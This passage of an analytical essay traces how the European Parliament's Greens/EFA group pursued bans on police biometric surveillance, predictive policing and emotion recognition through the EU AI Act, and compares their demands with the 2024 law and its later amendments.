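Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian EPP member, argued in the debate that AI, including facial recognition in public spaces, would let the police fight crime in a more targeted and efficient way. He thought Parliament should set a strong legal framework rather than give the police a free hand, but he found it "too easy" to call for bans without considering the difficulties officers face, as Computer Weekly reported.

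Ylva Johansson, the Commissioner for Home Affairs, took a similar view. Mangin reported in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* that she was concerned about fundamental rights but called AI "a necessary tool" for law enforcement. She also denied that the EU had to choose between protecting rights and protecting lives. According to Rogal, she gave the example of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, whose suspected killers were quickly arrested in July 2021 with what she said was the help of digital technology.

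The example supports using AI in investigations, but it is weaker as an argument against paragraph 31. The police were looking for particular suspects after a crime, which they could do in many ways without scanning everyone in a public place.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, replied to the EPP that AI was not a quick solution to crime or terrorism. "An AI camera will not detect radicalisation," she said, and automation could not replace police funding and community workers. She said a ban was feasible because San Francisco and Boston had already banned biometrics in public spaces. She also argued that crime had fallen where American police forces had replaced predictive policing with community policing.

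Her point about radicalisation is a good answer to anyone who expects cameras to prevent terrorism, but it does not answer Vandenkendelaere's claim that cameras could help find people the police are already looking for. The crime figures are also weak evidence, because crime could have fallen for other reasons. Parliament made a claim similar to hers in the resolution, after police in New York and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told visiting members that their forces had dropped predictive policing.

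Marcel Kolaja was more worried about who would control the cameras. He pointed out that two journalists had been murdered in the EU within a year and argued that facial recognition would give oligarchs more tools to persecute reporters. The EPP's requirement for a judge's approval was meant to prevent such abuse, so its value depends on how independent the judges are.

Some members who voted for the resolution did not share Breyer's view of the technology. Mangin reported that Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, wanted to invest in it "until it is good enough to serve our values". The moratorium fits that view because it ends once the technology and the law meet its conditions. The ban in paragraph 31 has no such conditions, so better software alone would not lift it.

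## Which of these positions became the group's demands on the AI Act, and what happened to them?

The Greens/EFA carried most of their positions on surveillance into the negotiations on the AI Act, and Parliament backed nearly all of them in June 2023. The national governments did not, and the 2024 law contains narrower versions of them. The Commission proposed a weaker liability scheme than Parliament had requested and later withdrew it.

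### The Commission's proposal and the group's answer

In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning the police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Remote biometric identification is the Act's term for identifying people at a distance by comparing their bodily features with a database. Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)* reproduces the Commission's explanation of the exceptions. The police could use the technology to search for victims of crime, including missing children, to respond to certain threats to life and to terrorist attacks, and to look for suspects in 32 categories of crime if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

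A court or an independent authority would have to approve each use in advance, except in emergencies. Searching recorded footage would be legal but high-risk. The ban did not apply to companies.

The group welcomed the proposal as a whole but not its exceptions for police use of facial recognition. In Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021), Breyer called the procedural requirements "a mere smokescreen" and warned that the proposal would bring facial recognition to the entire EU. This was exaggerated, because police could use the exceptions only in countries that passed a law allowing it. But he had reason to think the exceptions were broad, because the Commission had taken its 32 categories of crime from the European arrest warrant, and they include fraud and forgery as well as murder.

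Kim van Sparrentak was more positive. She wanted bans on manipulation by social media platforms and on the surveillance of workers, certification for every high-risk system, and a way for people to complain to the authorities.

The group also campaigned outside the negotiations. A week before the proposal, 40 members from several groups wrote to the Commission asking for a ban on biometric surveillance in public places. The group supported Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by civil-liberties organisations whose official EU petition fell far short of the million signatures it needed. It also cited a YouGov survey in ten countries, in which 55% of those who took a position opposed facial recognition in public spaces. Because that figure leaves out people with no opinion, it does not support the group's claim that most Europeans were opposed. According to Agence Europe's *Greens/EFA group in European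 Parliament calls for caution*, the group presented a study of biometric surveillance in the member states in October 2021, and Breyer said it showed that many of the technologies were ineffective against crime.

### From resolutions to amendments

The IMCO and LIBE committees were in charge of the Act. Van Sparrentak negotiated for the group in IMCO and Lagodinsky in LIBE. They tabled a large set of amendments with Alexandra Geese and the Finnish Green Alviina Alametsä. Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists many of them. Breyer tabled only ten amendments, all on biometric identification. So most of the group's demands on the Act came from Greens, whereas Pirates had led its work on the criminal-law resolution.

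Breyer wanted to ban remote biometric identification, whether the police used it live or on recorded footage. He warned that searching old footage would create a "surveillance time machine" that would let the authorities reconstruct someone's movements and contacts far into the past. The Greens' amendments would also have widened the definition of a publicly accessible space to include schools, offices, factories and virtual spaces.

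The table compares the main demands with the results.

| Subject | Position in 2020 or 2021 | Demand on the AI Act | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public | Ban on biometric mass surveillance by police | Ban for all users | Ban for all users | Ban for police, with three exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)) |
| After-the-fact identification | Covered by the same ban if it led to mass surveillance | Ban | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk, with limits on police use (Article 26(10)) |
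| Predictive policing | Parliament opposed predicting who will offend | Ban | Ban where it relies on profiling | Ban where it relies solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) |
| Emotion recognition | Lagodinsky: ban for providers of essential services | Ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education (Article 5(1)(f)) |
| Scoring of people | Ban | Clear limits on ranking people for benefits, loans and insurance | Ban on harmful scoring, public or private | Much the same (Article 5(1)(c)) |
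| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Before using high- or medium-risk systems | Before each new use of a listed high-risk system, and published | Required for nearly all listed high-risk systems | Mainly public bodies, public services, lenders and insurers (Article 27) |
| Police and court AI | High-risk "in all cases" | Outside assessment of high-risk systems | Listed uses, if the risk is significant | Listed uses, with exemptions (Article 6, Annex III) |
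| Environment | Reduce and remedy harm over a system's life | Reduce and record energy and resource use | Record energy and resource use | Mostly technical standards and voluntary codes (Articles 40 and 95) |
| Public information | Public access to code and data of some government systems | Publish impact assessments and information for people affected | Public register that includes authorities' uses | Public register, but a closed section for police and migration (Article 49) |

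Parliament's text of June 2023 is difficult to trace to particular amendments. Under the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), the group's amendments would fall without a vote if the committees adopted the negotiated compromises. Other groups also tabled some of the same amendments. Six sets of members, from the far right to the Left, wanted to delete an exemption for foreign authorities that cooperate with European police. They included the group and Petar Vitanov, the rapporteur on the 2021 resolution. The final law kept the exemption but made it conditional on safeguards.

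On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and rejected the EPP's exceptions for live recognition, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported. For the group this was a better result than the 2021 resolution, whose biometric ban had applied only to law enforcement. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), Lagodinsky called the bans "a big win for our group". He also said that none of them had been in the Commission's proposal, but the proposal already contained a partial ban on live identification.

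Greens, Socialists and members of the Left were among the signatories of a plenary amendment that would have added behavioural surveillance in public to the banned practices (European Parliament, 2023). Parliament's final position contains no such ban.

### Where did the law differ most from the demands?

The largest change was to biometric identification, where Parliament and the governments agreed on a text close to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Under Article 5(1)(h), the police may use live identification when strictly necessary to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent serious threats to life or terrorist attacks, or to find suspects. The suspected crime must be one of the 16 listed in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve the use, but in an emergency the police can start first and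 apply within 24 hours.

This is somewhat stricter than the Commission's version, which had 32 categories of crime and a three-year threshold, but much closer to the amendment that the EPP lost in October 2021 than to Breyer's ban. The law explicitly allows police to scan every face at a station to find a kidnapped child, so the legality of such a scan doesn't depend on whether it counts as mass surveillance.

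The ban also does not apply to a supermarket that scans its customers, although data protection law still restricts this. Parliament's version would have covered it. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only to the use of live systems, so companies may develop and sell them.

The group wanted to ban biometric identification in recorded footage, while Parliament would have allowed an exception for serious crimes (Pingen 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). The final law instead treats the technology as high-risk. Article 26(10) forbids the police from using it in an untargeted way and requires approval for searches, except for the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. The police therefore don't need approval in a common case, when they have a picture of an unknown person at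 a crime scene and want a name.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition does not cover the police or border guards, so a lie detector like the one in the iBorderCtrl project, which Parliament had criticised in 2021, would be classed as high-risk but not banned.

On impact assessments, the group got the principle it wanted but lost many of the details. The Greens' amendment would have required every organisation using a listed high-risk system to consult the people at risk, publish its assessment and repeat it regularly. An organisation that could not find adequate ways to reduce the risks could not have used the system. Parliament kept a version of that last rule in June 2023, but Article 27 of the final law omits it. That article requires an organisation to describe the risks and what it will do if they materialise, and then notify an authority.

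Most private companies do not have to carry out this assessment, even if they use high-risk AI such as recruitment software, whereas a council that uses AI to decide who gets benefits must do so. This rule is closer to Parliament's 2020 ethics resolution, which asked for assessments only by public authorities, than to what Lagodinsky wanted then or later.

The final law greatly weakened the group's environmental demands. The Greens wanted high-risk systems to measure and record how much energy and other resources they use, and Parliament agreed. The law instead provides for technical standards on reducing consumption and for voluntary codes. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document the models' energy use and give this information to the authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it.

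### How did the group judge the final law?

Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Too few members voted against the law for the group to have opposed it as a bloc, and its negotiators welcomed the result in a statement from Greens/EFA (2024). Lagodinsky said that protection against facial recognition "could have been more robust", but that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. He also cited the impact assessments, the environmental rules and the bans on some forms of predictive policing and emotion recognition. Van Sparrentak pointed to the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and argued that people would no longer "stand empty handed against a computer".

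Breyer rejected the deal, arguing that it gave governments instructions for introducing biometric mass surveillance when it should have protected people from it. The disagreement was mostly about priorities, since the deal offered much to those who wanted general rules for AI but did not meet the central demand of those who cared mainly about facial recognition in public. Lagodinsky's claim of a substantial improvement is fair for the Act as a whole but generous for live identification, where all three exceptions survived in narrower form.

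### What happened to the liability request?

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, partly in response to Parliament's 2020 resolution. The proposal left out the main features of Axel Voss's scheme, including strict liability for operators of high-risk systems and compulsory insurance. The Commission would have reconsidered these only five years after the rules took effect.

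The Commission's proposal focused instead on proof. A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and under certain conditions it would presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, though the company could try to disprove this. The Commission therefore did more to address Marcel Kolaja's concern about the difficulty of proof than Parliament had.

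In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is the main measure that remains at EU level. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. In April 2021 Breyer had asked for clear rules on damage from accidents with automated parcel drones and from discriminatory hiring decisions. A person injured by a defective drone can use the new directive, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program generally cannot, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination.

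### Changes to the Act up to December 2026

The AI Act's original bans, including the one on live identification, have applied since February 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for areas such as biometrics, employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The postponed duties include the impact assessments and the limits on searching recorded footage.

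Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Van Sparrentak said in the Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026) that the group had kept deregulation "to a minimum". That claim is hard to reconcile with a 16-month delay to rules the group had demanded for years. She was mainly pleased with a new ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

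The group had not asked for this ban in 2020 or 2021, but the ban helps test the group's claims of credit. In March 2026 Greens/EFA credited its own initiative for the ban in Parliament's text. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reported that France and Spain had also championed the ban, and that the Council added it to its position a day before Parliament did. The group may well have started the idea in Parliament, but the governments wanted the ban too, which was the crucial difference from biometric identification.

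The new ban also shows why van Sparrentak had asked for strong enforcement in 2021. When the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" platforms in the EU were still online, according to an analysis cited in APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026). Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce it.

### Did the resolutions prepare the ground?

In the memorandum accompanying its proposal for the AI Act, the Commission stated that it had taken the 2020 ethics resolution into account. Recital 5 of the proposal describes the protection of ethical principles as "specifically requested by the European Parliament" and cites the resolution in a footnote. The final law keeps the phrase in recital 8.

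The resolution's influence on the proposal is much harder to show. Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI in 2019, before she took office. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 already included the idea of a closed list of high-risk uses, eight months before Parliament voted. Parliament and the Commission may therefore have reached similar texts because both started from the White Paper. Lagodinsky and Geese had also tried to replace the closed list with a different approach.

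The criminal-law resolution of 2021 came after the proposal, so it could have affected only the negotiations. Several people worked on both. Lagodinsky and Brando Benifei had both signed the open letter defending the biometric ban, and Benifei then led Parliament's work on the Act with Dragoș Tudorache. The continuity is even clearer for the impact assessments, which Lagodinsky asked for in 2020 and negotiated on in 2023.

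But the data protection authorities were calling for the same bans. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the proposal. They called for a ban on using AI to recognise people by their features in public spaces, in any context. They also wanted to ban most emotion recognition and extend the ban on social scoring to private companies.

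The authorities probably influenced the resolution. Parliament's demand for a permanent ban on recognising "gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice" closely follows a list in the joint opinion, and the Supervisor had already used that list in June 2020. Breyer's first amendment came four days before the Supervisor's 2020 opinion, so he did not copy his proposed ban from it. The authorities' support may still have made the ban easier for other members to accept.

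In November 2021, 123 civil society organisations also issued a joint statement with nine recommendations for the Act, and they later checked the committees' draft report against these, according to AlgorithmWatch. Access Now's *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act* credited that draft with a ban on predicting individuals' crimes, in line with the joint statement, but criticised it for leaving out emotion recognition. In May 2022, shortly before members tabled their amendments, campaigners published ready-made legal wording on biometric identification and emotion recognition. The German anti-trafficking network KOK links to this wording in its recommendations on police AI. Breyer and the Greens tabled their amendments separately, but their definitions of biometric identification contained the same unusual sentence about warning notices and "pre-enrolment". They could have agreed on it among themselves,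 but they could also plausibly have taken it from a campaigners' draft.

After the votes of 2023 and 2024, the group's negotiators Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak credited the group's own efforts. Neither mentioned the resolutions, so their statements do not settle the matter.

Renew's behaviour is the best evidence that the 2021 vote did not decide Parliament's position on the Act. The group had voted unanimously for the resolution, yet Tudorache, a Renew member and one of the Act's two rapporteurs, still opposed a full ban on live identification in early 2022. In September he announced that the prevailing position in Parliament was to support one, which Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* called a "definite U-turn". The resolution may have helped the ban's supporters win him over, since Renew members would have had to explain why they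 no longer supported a ban they had voted for, but data protection authorities and campaigners may also have helped.
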